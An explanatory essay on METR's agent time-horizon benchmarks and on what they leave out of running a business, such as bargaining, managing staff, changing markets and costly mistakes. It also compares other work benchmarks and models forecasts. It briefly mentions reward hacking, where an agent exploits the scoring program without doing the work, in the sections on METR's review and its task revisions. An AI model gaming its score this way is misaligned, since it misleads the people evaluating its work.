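# What agent time-horizon tests leave out of running a business

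## How a task-horizon suite measures an agent

A time-horizon test estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a browser, email or a payment card. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model those tools, a memory and instructions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs the main test of this kind. Its results show horizons growing exponentially since 2019, and people extend that trend to estimate when agents could do much larger jobs than those in the test, such as running a business. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software work, whereas running a business also involves bargaining, managing staff and suppliers, arranging deliveries and judging where a market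 is going, so how METR arrives at its numbers matters a good deal.

AI models are usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, said that models do badly on a new benchmark, developers improve them until they score near the maximum, and the field moves on to a harder one, so no single scale connects a model from 2017 with one from 2025. METR therefore put human working time on the vertical axis. This places a question that takes a person three seconds and a programming project that takes a day on the same scale, along with the models that can complete them.

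### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. METR first contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. The human baseline for a task is the time a successful attempt takes. If several people succeed, METR uses the geometric mean, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. Failed attempts do not count towards the baseline, and outside the very shortest tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time instead.

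The agent then attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study, six in METR's current practice). A program scores each run, and METR turns the score into plain success or failure; where a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at the human level. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which the agent earns the score by exploiting the scoring program without doing the work. Finally METR fits a curve to the agent's record:

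P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each agent has its own fitted values of β, which sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three points. For the half-hour tasks, log 120 − log 30 = log 4 ≈ 1.39 (in natural logarithms), and σ(1.39) ≈ 0.80. For the eight-hour tasks, the difference is −1.39, which gives 0.20. On the same curve, the agent has about a 5% chance of completing a forty-hour task, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.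 Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, which the curve does not show. METR's tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always solved about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

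Using logarithms also assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models by fitting a flexible curve to the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A small improvement in ability could therefore take a model through that flat range, so a tenfold gain there represents much less progress than a tenfold gain later.

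### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks in three parts. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench added seven machine-learning engineering problems of eight hours each. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) added 66 single steps of one to 30 seconds, which METR needed to place models from before 2023 on the scale. One of the shortest tasks is to say which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another and write a script to convert it. One eight-hour task is to take a program that tests trading strategies on past data and make it run up to 30 times faster, without doing any trading.

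Rein gave several reasons for staying with software. The dangers METR worries about most involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research; AI developers concentrate their efforts in those fields; and a program can check the answers. He acknowledged that agents may be much worse at work the developers have neglected, which would mean that software results overstate what agents can do in general. He conjectured that if the training methods are general, extending them to other work may be largely a matter of commercial effort, but he treated this as an open question.

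In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the human times for the other 26 are estimates. The suite therefore has the fewest tasks and the least human timing at the long end of the scale, which matters most for anything resembling a business.

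### Horizons and doubling times

The table gives 50% horizons on the enlarged suite. All but the last date from January, before METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026, so METR's current figures for those models differ somewhat. The last value, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is from April, when *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) took it from METR's page.

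| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 | METR |
| o3 | 2 h 1 | 1 h 14 to 3 h 21 | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 | 1 h 57 to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 | 2 h 50 to 12 h 9 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |

The doubling time is how long it takes the best agents' horizon to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240). METR's estimates on the enlarged suite were 131 days for models since 2023 (interval 107 to 161) and 89 days for models since 2024, for which it gave no interval. The "four months" often quoted in the press is close to the 131-day figure.

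Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and a fifth shorter on the new one, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose. METR thinks the estimates changed because the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. All of them came from the same collection of software problems. If changing the tasks within one field can shift the doubling time by a fifth, there is little reason to expect the same doubling time on a suite of purchasing negotiations, though nothing here shows that it would be longer.

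Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, carried the uncertainty about each task's human time through to the results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data could not settle. In a note for METR on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa reports a colleague's similar concern that most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort how fast progress looked in 2025.

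Even a rough time horizon is hard to estimate for agents near the top of the suite, because METR needs both tasks the agent solves and tasks it fails. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to limit the estimate from above. The upper end of its interval is therefore 13 times the lower, compared with about four times for GPT-5. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. As of August, that was still the latest addition to METR's tracker.

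Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's remedy, an updated suite, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. The article reports that METR found some abilities still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In one task models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Those tasks still concern AI research, so they suggest that models' judgment is weak even within METR's own field.

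### What a horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and counts work as long only when each step depends on earlier ones. This favours agents in some trades, since much of a shop's year may consist of repeated short tasks, but it does not help them with decisions whose consequences accumulate.

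METR compares agents with contractors who get the same instructions and know nothing else about the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the maintainers, who already knew the code. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Measured in maintainers' hours, a two-hour horizon would shrink to between 7 and 24 minutes. The sample is small and comes from one organisation, but an agent that takes over from an owner who has dealt with the same suppliers for ten years is like a contractor taking over from a maintainer.

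A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work where mistakes cost money. The critic Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite looks exhausted only at 50%, and that it has plenty of headroom left at 80% or 95%. He is right that the headline figure leaves out reliability. METR replies that the 80% horizon has doubled at nearly the same pace (every 204 days in the original study). But both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not fully independent, as Kwa acknowledges, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A 99% horizon can't be measured yet. Kwa estimates that this would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each length band, with almost no faulty ones.

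Horizons also vary with the subject matter. Kwa reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when agents have to operate a computer by looking at the screen. He also cannot explain why the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, did not correlate with a model's success at it. Price ought to be a fair stand-in for hours of work. If it isn't one even within programming, the link between a horizon and economic value is looser than people might conclude from the chart.

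Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as a landmark, partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed humans at founding startups, among other things. They add that their own trend covers only software and research tasks, while Ngo's claim is about tasks in general. Applying the trend to founding startups therefore requires assuming that the other abilities a business demands improve along with programming.

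If agents were 64 times weaker at bargaining than at software but improved equally fast at both, bargaining would stay six doublings behind. If they improved more slowly at bargaining, the gap would widen, and the software trend would be no guide to when agents could bargain well enough. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data that a widening gap has already opened between METR's extrapolated line and real research work inside OpenAI. It is also unclear what a time horizon would mean for a business. Kwa asks whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project given a manager's usual feedback, or given none at all. He writes that METR had no tasks in which the agent goes back and forth with a human, so the question has no right answer.

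## What the suites leave out of running a business

In an appendix to the original study, Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and acknowledge that these might keep the trend from carrying over to real work. They had software engineers and researchers in mind. All five differences are larger for someone who runs a shop, and the list leaves out some of what a shop needs.

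### METR's five differences

A program scores every task, so solutions must be in a form it can read. This limits how a task can be done and leaves less room for value judgments. A shopkeeper can check the week's takings, but they may be high because the shop ran down its stock or overcharged a customer who will never come back, and it can take months to find out which.

None of the tasks involves another autonomous agent. Kwa and colleagues expect tasks to be harder when an agent must cooperate or compete with others, because it has to plan strategically, coordinate in real time and predict what the others will do. Most of a shopkeeper's day involves a counterparty, such as a customer, supplier, worker or rival. Agreeing a price with a wholesaler may take ten minutes if he wants the sale, and may be impossible if he knows that the shop has nowhere else to buy. Bargaining is therefore an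 opponent-dependent demand, meaning that its difficulty depends on how able the counterparty is, so it has no fixed length to plot on METR's scale.

None of the very short tasks, and few of the longer ones, require making good use of a limited resource. Two exceptions were among the tasks that models did worst on for their length. In these, models had to guess a hidden function while probing it sparingly, which is a little like finding out what customers want by buying stock and seeing whether it sells.

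Very few tasks penalize a single mistake, apart from submitting an answer too early. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with chess, where one blunder can eliminate most of a player's chance of winning. A programmer who breaks something can usually restore the old version and try again, but a shopkeeper who orders ten crates of strawberries instead of one has to pay for all ten.

Finally, the test environment usually doesn't change until the agent acts. In a real shop, milk goes off and competitors cut their prices while the agent is still deciding. Time also passes when there is nothing to decide. An agent that writes an order in seconds may still wait days for the delivery, and a better model does not remove that delay.

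Kwa and colleagues also write that no task requires a mouse, and that an agent can solve every HCAST task by editing text from a command line. No task requires cooperating or competing with humans, they add, although real engineers and researchers have to coordinate with managers and colleagues. In his later note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration. METR says on its tracker page that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because jobs involve dealing with other people.

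The nearest thing to management in the original suite is a group of multiple-choice questions that take a person a few seconds. One kind asks which team at a company should investigate an alert, and another asks what action a request calls for. Deciding who should do a job is part of managing, but the questions don't test what to do when the team replies that it is busy or that the alert is somebody else's problem.

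### Opponents in the suite

A footnote in the same paper seems to contradict the claim about other agents. Kwa and colleagues mention five tasks that involve writing code robust to an adversary, and report that models improved greatly on tasks that required defeating an opposing strategy.

The two statements are consistent if "autonomous agent" excludes a program that attacks what the agent has written. One of the properties METR uses to rate tasks is an exploited weakness, which it defines to include attacks by opposing programs as well as agents, and attacks on the agent's output as well as on the agent. In the five tasks, the agent prepares something and the opponent then tests it. Some business work has this form. For example, a refund policy has to hold up against customers who look for ways to abuse it, and progress on adversarial coding tasks might well carry over to drafting one.

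Haggling differs from writing robust code because the opponent can influence the agent while it is deciding. A supplier can invent a competing offer, appeal to an old friendship or set a false deadline, then change tactics depending on the reply. Improvement at writing robust code is weak evidence that agents can handle such an opponent.

### How managers spend their time

Time-use studies give some idea of how much of a manager's work these gaps cover. For *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School had the assistants of 27 chief executives record what their bosses did around the clock for 13 weeks. The executives spent 72% of their working time in meetings. They spent 36% of it reacting to events as they unfolded, work that a static environment cannot produce.

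Those executives ran very large companies. In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) studied a wider range of firms with a less intensive method. They collected a week of diary entries for each of 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries, mostly through daily phone calls to the executive or an assistant. On average, the executives spent about 70% of their time interacting with other people, and much of the rest travelling and preparing for those interactions.

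Neither sample includes corner shops, whose owners keep the books and stack the shelves as well as dealing with people. The share of time spent on an activity also doesn't measure its difficulty. An agent could exchange messages with forty employees at once, and could skip meetings that people hold only because they can't read each other's files. The figures therefore show that a task-horizon suite leaves out the activity on which the people in charge spend most of their hours, but not that 70% of running a business is beyond the reach of such a suite.

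The table compares the main demands of running a business with METR's documents on the suite. The entries are based mainly on the description of the original 170 tasks. The tasks METR added in January 2026 also came from HCAST, so the enlarged suite probably differs little.

| Demand | Example in a shop | In METR's suite? |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Agreeing a price with a wholesaler | No |
| Resisting manipulation | Refusing to pay a fake invoice | Barely: a few tasks with an opposing program |
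| Managing workers | Finding cover when an assistant is ill | No, apart from seconds-long questions about who should handle a request |
| Managing suppliers | Chasing a late delivery | No |
| Physical work and logistics | Unloading and shelving stock | No |
| Coping with a changing market | Responding to a rival's price cut | No market; environments are mostly static |
| Spending limited money | Dividing a stock budget between products | Rarely |
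| Avoiding costly mistakes | Checking a large order before sending it | Very rarely |
| Judging without a clear score | Deciding whether to refund a regular customer | Little, because a program does the scoring |
| Using visual software | Ordering through a supplier's website | No task needs a mouse |
| Handling records and data | Converting a supplier's price list into the shop's format | Yes |

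The last row matters because a business has plenty of such work. Stock records, price lists, tax returns and the shop's website all resemble the suite's tasks, and an agent may be able to take them over long before it can run the shop.

### The 16 messiness factors

METR tried to measure how much its tasks differ from real work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that they thought were typical of real tasks and likely to affect how well agents do. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of these properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and the total, from 0 to 16, is the task's messiness score. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details. Agents succeed less often on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict.

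Five of the factors come closest to business, and their definitions are narrower than their names suggest:

- *Exploited weakness* requires competition against agents or programs that actively take advantage of poor play. A customer who is merely hard to please would not count.
- *Real-time coordination* covers work with other agents or services, but also the running of several processes in parallel. A task can earn this point with no other party involved, for example by requiring several training runs at once. Watching a single run does not count.
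- *Dynamic environment* means that the surroundings change in ways that matter to success even if the agent does nothing, and that they do so for a significant part of the task.
- *Irreversible mistakes* applies if a fairly weak practitioner, at the 20th percentile of people with a background in the field, would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work.
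- *Limited resource* requires something that the agent can use only once and cannot easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses. Using it well must matter more to the result than using the ordinary allowance of time and computing well.

Suppose an agent runs a small grocery for a week while the owner is away. It has $2,000 to spend on stock, a part-time assistant to direct, a wholesaler who delivers twice a week, and an instruction to look after the place. The marks below show how far this business might be from the suite, but they are only illustrative because METR has never rated such a task. One column assumes that the owner comes back and judges the week as a whole. The other assumes that a program scores only the closing cash balance and that the agent knows this.

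| Factor | In the grocery | Owner judges | Cash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task from real life | A full week of an ordinary trade | 1 | 1 |
| Limited resource | $2,000 for stock | 1 | 1 |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't take back what it has sold | 1 | 1 |
| Irreversible mistakes | Ordering too much fresh food on Monday | 1 | 1 |
| Dynamic environment | Food spoils whether or not the agent acts | 1 | 1 |
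| Causes hard to separate | Sales rise after a new display and a sunny weekend | 1 | 1 |
| Scoring not purely automatic | The owner looks over the shop | 1 | 0 |
| Unstated purpose that the scorer checks | Emptying the shelves raises cash but ruins next week | 1 | 0 |
| Scoring rule partly hidden | Nobody has said what a regular's goodwill is worth | 1 | 0 |
| Exploited weakness | The wholesaler charges more if the agent seems desperate | 1 | 1 |
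| No means of checking the score midway | The till does not measure goodwill | 1 | 0 |
| Real-time coordination | A delivery arrives while the assistant has a queue | 1 | 1 |
| Agent must modify itself or build itself a tool | Not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Agent must improve its general ability | Not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Information seeking | Finding out what sells on Saturdays | 1 | 1 |
| Novel situation | No unusual twist in an ordinary week | 0 | 0 |
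| **Total** | | **13** | **9** |

Both totals are above the highest in METR's suite. Some of the marks are debatable, and a stricter rater who dropped two would bring the cash-only version down to 7, inside the suite's range. The four-point gap between the columns is more instructive, because the shop, staff and customers are the same in both. The cash-only total is lower because someone chose a score that a program could compute. That score would also reward the agent for selling everything on Sunday night.

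The count still leaves out a lot. Each factor is worth one point, so a wholesaler who probes for weakness all week adds no more to the score than the need to look up Saturday's sales. No factor covers persuading someone, earning trust, motivating an employee, obeying employment law or lifting a box. A software task could therefore score 9 and be nothing like running the grocery. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the factors partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them, so the list may fit later models less well.

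Witkin's *Against the METR graph* treats the messier half of METR's tasks as the more realistic half and argues that METR should have made the results on it the headline. That argument is reasonable for software engineering, but it doesn't go far enough for a business, because the messier half contains no customers, suppliers or staff either.

### Why designers leave these demands out

METR left these demands out knowingly, mostly because they conflict with a test's need for a score, a human completion time, or conditions that stay the same from one attempt to the next.

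Human scoring is slow, and unreliable unless the scorers know the work well. In the trial on METR's own code issues, Kwa and colleagues dropped automatic scoring and had people grade each solution as they would review a colleague's work. The code's maintainers took about 3.5 minutes per solution, and their scores correlated at 88 to 91%. Outside contractors took 8 minutes, and their scores correlated at only 50 to 60%. If the same holds for a shop, only someone who knows that shop could judge the week well, so each shop would need its own judge.

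Timing human professionals is the largest expense. Witkin reports that METR paid the professionals who timed its HCAST tasks $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for speed and success, and estimates that each task had about three successful attempts. On the longer tasks, more than half of the attempts often failed. At that failure rate, getting three successful attempts at a 40-hour week in a grocery would take six or more attempts, or at least 240 hours of work. This single task would cost $12,000 to $24,000 before bonuses and any payment to the people who play the customers. Kwa and colleagues say they included few tasks where mistakes are heavily penalized, partly to hold down the cost of human timing, because an early slip that ruins an attempt wastes everything the contractor does afterwards.

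Repeating a task under the same conditions is easy when the task is a folder of files. According to METR, evaluating one model takes about a thousand runs, which could in theory finish in a day. If each run needed a person to deal with the agent for an hour, the evaluation would take about a thousand hours of human labour. The conditions would also change between runs, because a wholesaler who has already bargained with five agents knows what the sixth is likely to accept, which makes the sixth agent's task harder. Some simulated businesses use an AI model as the wholesaler instead, but then the result depends on how well that model bargains.

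Quality control also leaves out parts of running a business. When METR enlarged the suite, it revised or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, they invited reward hacking, or their scoring contained errors. These changes were sensible, but a shopkeeper regularly gets confusing instructions, from landlords and tax offices among others, and has to act on them. METR also made sure that a person had completed every task in the original suite at least once. A shopkeeper has no such assurance that success is possible, since some shops would lose money whoever ran them.

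Naam calls the outcome a selection bias, because tests that a machine must mark as success or failure favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones, even within computer science. Kwa's note for METR adds a reason why this bias makes models look more capable than they are. AI developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks, and they can use any task that a program can grade. To write gradable tasks that don't overstate real ability, a test designer would have to build more realistic environments than the developers have, which Kwa calls hard. The suite therefore mostly leaves out demands that developers also find it hard to train models on. That is a reason to expect agents to be weaker at those demands, but it doesn't show whether agents improve at them more slowly.

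METR's November update loosens one of the five constraints, because METR's own staff judged some of the work. According to Newsroom America, which quotes the MIT Technology Review report, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. But Kinniment and colleagues use the suite to follow AI research, so they have little reason to include a wholesaler in its tasks.

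### Other benchmarks of paid work

Three other benchmarks come closer to ordinary employment, and each supplies part of what METR's suite lacks.

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) has the widest range of occupations, covering 44, including general managers and supervisors of retail staff. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compare the model's output with a human's without knowing which is which, so the test doesn't depend on automatic scoring. But the model receives a request with some reference files and returns a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation in one go. It can't ask the client to clarify the request, and nothing happens after delivery. For a retail supervisor, this tests whether a model can draw up a staff rota, but not whether it can get people to turn up for their shifts.

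The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The projects average nearly 30 hours of human work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The benchmark excludes projects that require dealing with the client or belonging to a team, so it covers the part of freelancing that comes after the freelancer has won the job and agreed the terms.

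Only TheAgentCompany simulates other people. Kwa and colleagues cite it as an example of multi-agent interaction in a relatively realistic setting. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software company with its own file store, project tracker and chat system, and had AI models play the employees. Its 175 tasks include administrative, financial and personnel work as well as programming, and in many of them the agent has to get information from a colleague. One agent that could not find the right person on the chat system gave another user that person's name. A command-line task could hardly have revealed this kind of failure, which in a real company might have sent confidential information to the wrong person.

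The simulated colleagues, however, cooperate with the agent. They may not know an answer, but they don't hold out for a better price or try to talk the agent into a bad deal. None of the three benchmarks includes a competitor, a market that changes during the task, money that the agent can lose, or physical work.

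## Whether missing demands slow the trend or only lower the score

A demand that the test suites leave out can affect a forecast in four ways. With a *constant lag*, agents are worse at the demand than at software by a fixed factor but improve at the same rate. With a *slower trend*, they improve at it more slowly than at software, so the gap widens. An *opponent-dependent demand* gets harder or easier depending on how capable the counterparty is. An *outside limit*, such as employment law or a delivery time, is not removed by a better model. Each pattern requires a different calculation, and the resulting dates can be many years apart.

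### The arithmetic of the four patterns

In an appendix to their study, Kwa and colleagues compare a constant lag with a slower trend. They start from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and ask when a model would reach one working month, or 167 hours. That is about a 257-fold increase, or eight doublings, which would take 4.8 years from o1's release. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, or 0.6 years. Doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years, because all eight doublings take twice as long. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger gaps.

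| Assumption about the demand | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Years to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as software | 8 | 218 days | 4.8 |
| Horizon half as long | 9 | 218 days | 5.4 |
| Horizon 64 times shorter | 14 | 218 days | 8.4 |
| Doubling time 1.5 times as long | 8 | 327 days | 7.2 |
| Doubling time twice as long | 8 | 436 days | 9.6 |
| 64 times shorter, and doubling time twice as long | 14 | 436 days | 16.7 |

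Kwa and colleagues consider long forecasts much more sensitive to the growth rate than to a constant lag, because the lag would have to be about 256-fold to cause as much delay as a doubling time twice as long. But a constant lag matters more, relative to the rate, as the software horizon approaches the target. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is fewer than four doublings from a working month, or 1.4 years at 131 days per doubling. If agents started with the same horizon on another demand as on software, a doubling time twice as long would add another 1.4 years, while a constant 64-fold lag would add 2.2 years.

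A single measurement can't distinguish the two patterns. Suppose agents are equally good at software and purchasing today, and that their horizon doubles every 131 days in software and every 262 days in purchasing. After four years, their software horizon would be about 48 times as long as their purchasing horizon. Someone who first measured purchasing at that point could easily mistake the gap for a constant lag. A second measurement a year later would show that the gap had grown by a further factor of 2.6.

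Neither calculation suits bargaining, because the other side may be improving too. Chess ratings are a better model, since they predict a result from the difference between two players' ratings. If A is the agent's ability and B the counterparty's, the agent's chance of coming out ahead is σ(A − B), with the same σ as in METR's curve. Suppose the two start level and A rises by one unit a year. Against a wholesaler whose ability never changes, the agent's chance rises from 50% to 73% after one year and 95% after three. If the wholesaler uses an agent that improves just as fast, the chance stays at 50%, however long the agent's time horizon on software tasks becomes. A shop can survive on even terms, as most human traders do, but it is in more trouble if a fraudster's model improves faster than its own.

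Chess also shows how misleading a time horizon can be in a contest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, cites Tamay Besiroglu's point that an analysis like METR's would have given chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Epoch acknowledges that converting chess ratings to human time is speculative, but those programs could not have done a day's work of any other kind.

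An outside limit caps the gain from better agents. If opening a shop takes 20 days of work followed by 60 days of waiting for a licence and the first deliveries, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person finishes in 62 days instead of 80. An infinitely fast agent would still need 60. A good agent may shorten the wait by applying earlier or choosing a quicker supplier, so the limit is the part of the wait that planning can't remove.

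### How one weak demand affects the rest

Suppose a month in the grocery goes well only if the agent buys stock at workable prices, avoids fraud, keeps the staff coming in and keeps the records straight. If it manages each of these 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, all four go well in 81% of months (0.95⁴). If its success at buying falls to 50%, all four go well in only 43% of months, and perfecting the other three would raise that only to 50%. Buying is then a separate bottleneck, and agents can't run the business reliably until they get better at it, however fast they improve at software tasks.

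The economist Michael Kremer based his O-ring theory of production (1993) on this kind of multiplication and named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory implies that improving a weak part is worth more when the other parts are good. Raising the grocery agent's success rate at buying from 50% to 60% adds almost 9 percentage points to its overall success rate if its rate on each of the other three parts is 95%, but just over 1 point if each is 50%. Progress on the software-like parts of a business therefore gives developers more reason to work on the rest.

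Multiplying the success rates gives too low a score when failures tend to coincide. If four demands were each met 95% of the time and always failed together, all four would still be met 95% of the time. Multiplying also treats each demand as pass or fail, but a shop that bargains badly usually just pays too much, which can still put it out of business. If stock costs 70 cents per dollar of sales and profit is 3 cents, overpaying by 5% turns the profit into a loss.

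Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another. At zero, the scarcest input sets the output. At any value below one, output has a ceiling as long as one input stays fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI research, uses a central value of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83. In the standard formula with four equally weighted tasks, unlimited supplies of three of them would multiply output about ninefold at 0.61, several hundredfold at 0.83, and not at all at 0. One weak task could therefore prevent any gain or barely limit it, and the elasticity for a shop may differ from the one for a research laboratory.

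A business can also pay others to do what it does badly, as firms already do with carriers, accountants and recruitment agencies. Suppose a good month is worth $10,000 more to the grocery than a bad one. Hiring a human buyer who succeeds 95% of the time would raise the chance of a good month from 43% to 81%. That increase is worth about $3,900, so the agent should be willing to pay the buyer up to that amount. Outsourcing works well for deliveries but much less well for judging whom to trust, because the agent still has to choose the contractor, agree a fee and notice when the work is poor.

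### The messiness test

METR used its messiness scores to check whether the features of real work only lower agents' scores or also slow their progress. To measure the effect on scores, Kwa and colleagues predicted the success rate on each HCAST task from its length and subtracted the prediction from the actual rate. The result, which they call the excess success rate, was about 8.1 percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of its variation (R² = 0.251).

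A later appendix defines excess success differently, dividing the difference between the actual and predicted success rates by the predicted rate. If length predicts 50% and an agent manages 40%, its excess success is −10 points by subtraction and −20% as a ratio. If length predicts 10% and the agent manages 5%, the figures are −5 points and −50%. The 8.1 figure is in points, so reading it as a proportion of the predicted rate would underestimate the effect. When excess success is measured as a ratio, different models' results still correlate at 0.38 (compared with 0.71 for raw success rates), so something besides length makes the same tasks hard for many models.

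The 8.1-point slope can't be extrapolated to a business. Going from the suite's average score of 3.2 to the owner-judged grocery week's 13 would subtract 79 points from an agent's expected success rate, so any agent that started below 79% would end up below zero. Kwa and colleagues describe the straight line as a rough approximation, and it does not hold even roughly above a score of 8, where their tasks stop.

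To measure how messiness affects progress, Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no plateau in the messier half and no sign of a much slower trend. This is evidence that performance on messier tasks lags by a constant amount, though they note that their checks don't rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate software engineering jobs.

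Equal gains in percentage points also don't quite mean equal doubling times. A rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six. Because METR's curve is based on odds, the horizons of two halves that gain the same number of points can grow at different rates, and the messier half's could grow faster.

Critics mostly object that the test had no very messy tasks. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes an argument like Naam's about selection bias. It adds that a benchmark can include only problems whose solution someone already knows how to recognise, and that those tend to be easier than other problems. In the comments, one reader called the messiness result very weak evidence that such a bias matters much, but added that METR has no very messy tasks. Another replied that messiness affects how well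 a model performs at a given moment and that the trend was similar in the messier and less messy halves. The reply is right about the tasks METR had, but it doesn't show that the trend would be similar for running a shop for a week, which is outside their range.

The sub-hour comparison is even narrower, because messier tasks tend to be longer and the suite has very few short tasks with a high messiness score. The matching 40-point rises therefore come from a group with little really messy work. Witkin points out that no model in the original study had a success rate above 30% on the messier half as a whole, including long tasks.

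METR chose the messiness factors partly because they troubled the models of the time, which biases the result in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues expect this choice to exaggerate the link between messiness and failure. It would also have counted most heavily against the newest models, whose weaknesses people had in mind, and so made progress on messy tasks look slower than it was. Models still improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, which makes the finding somewhat stronger within the range METR tested.

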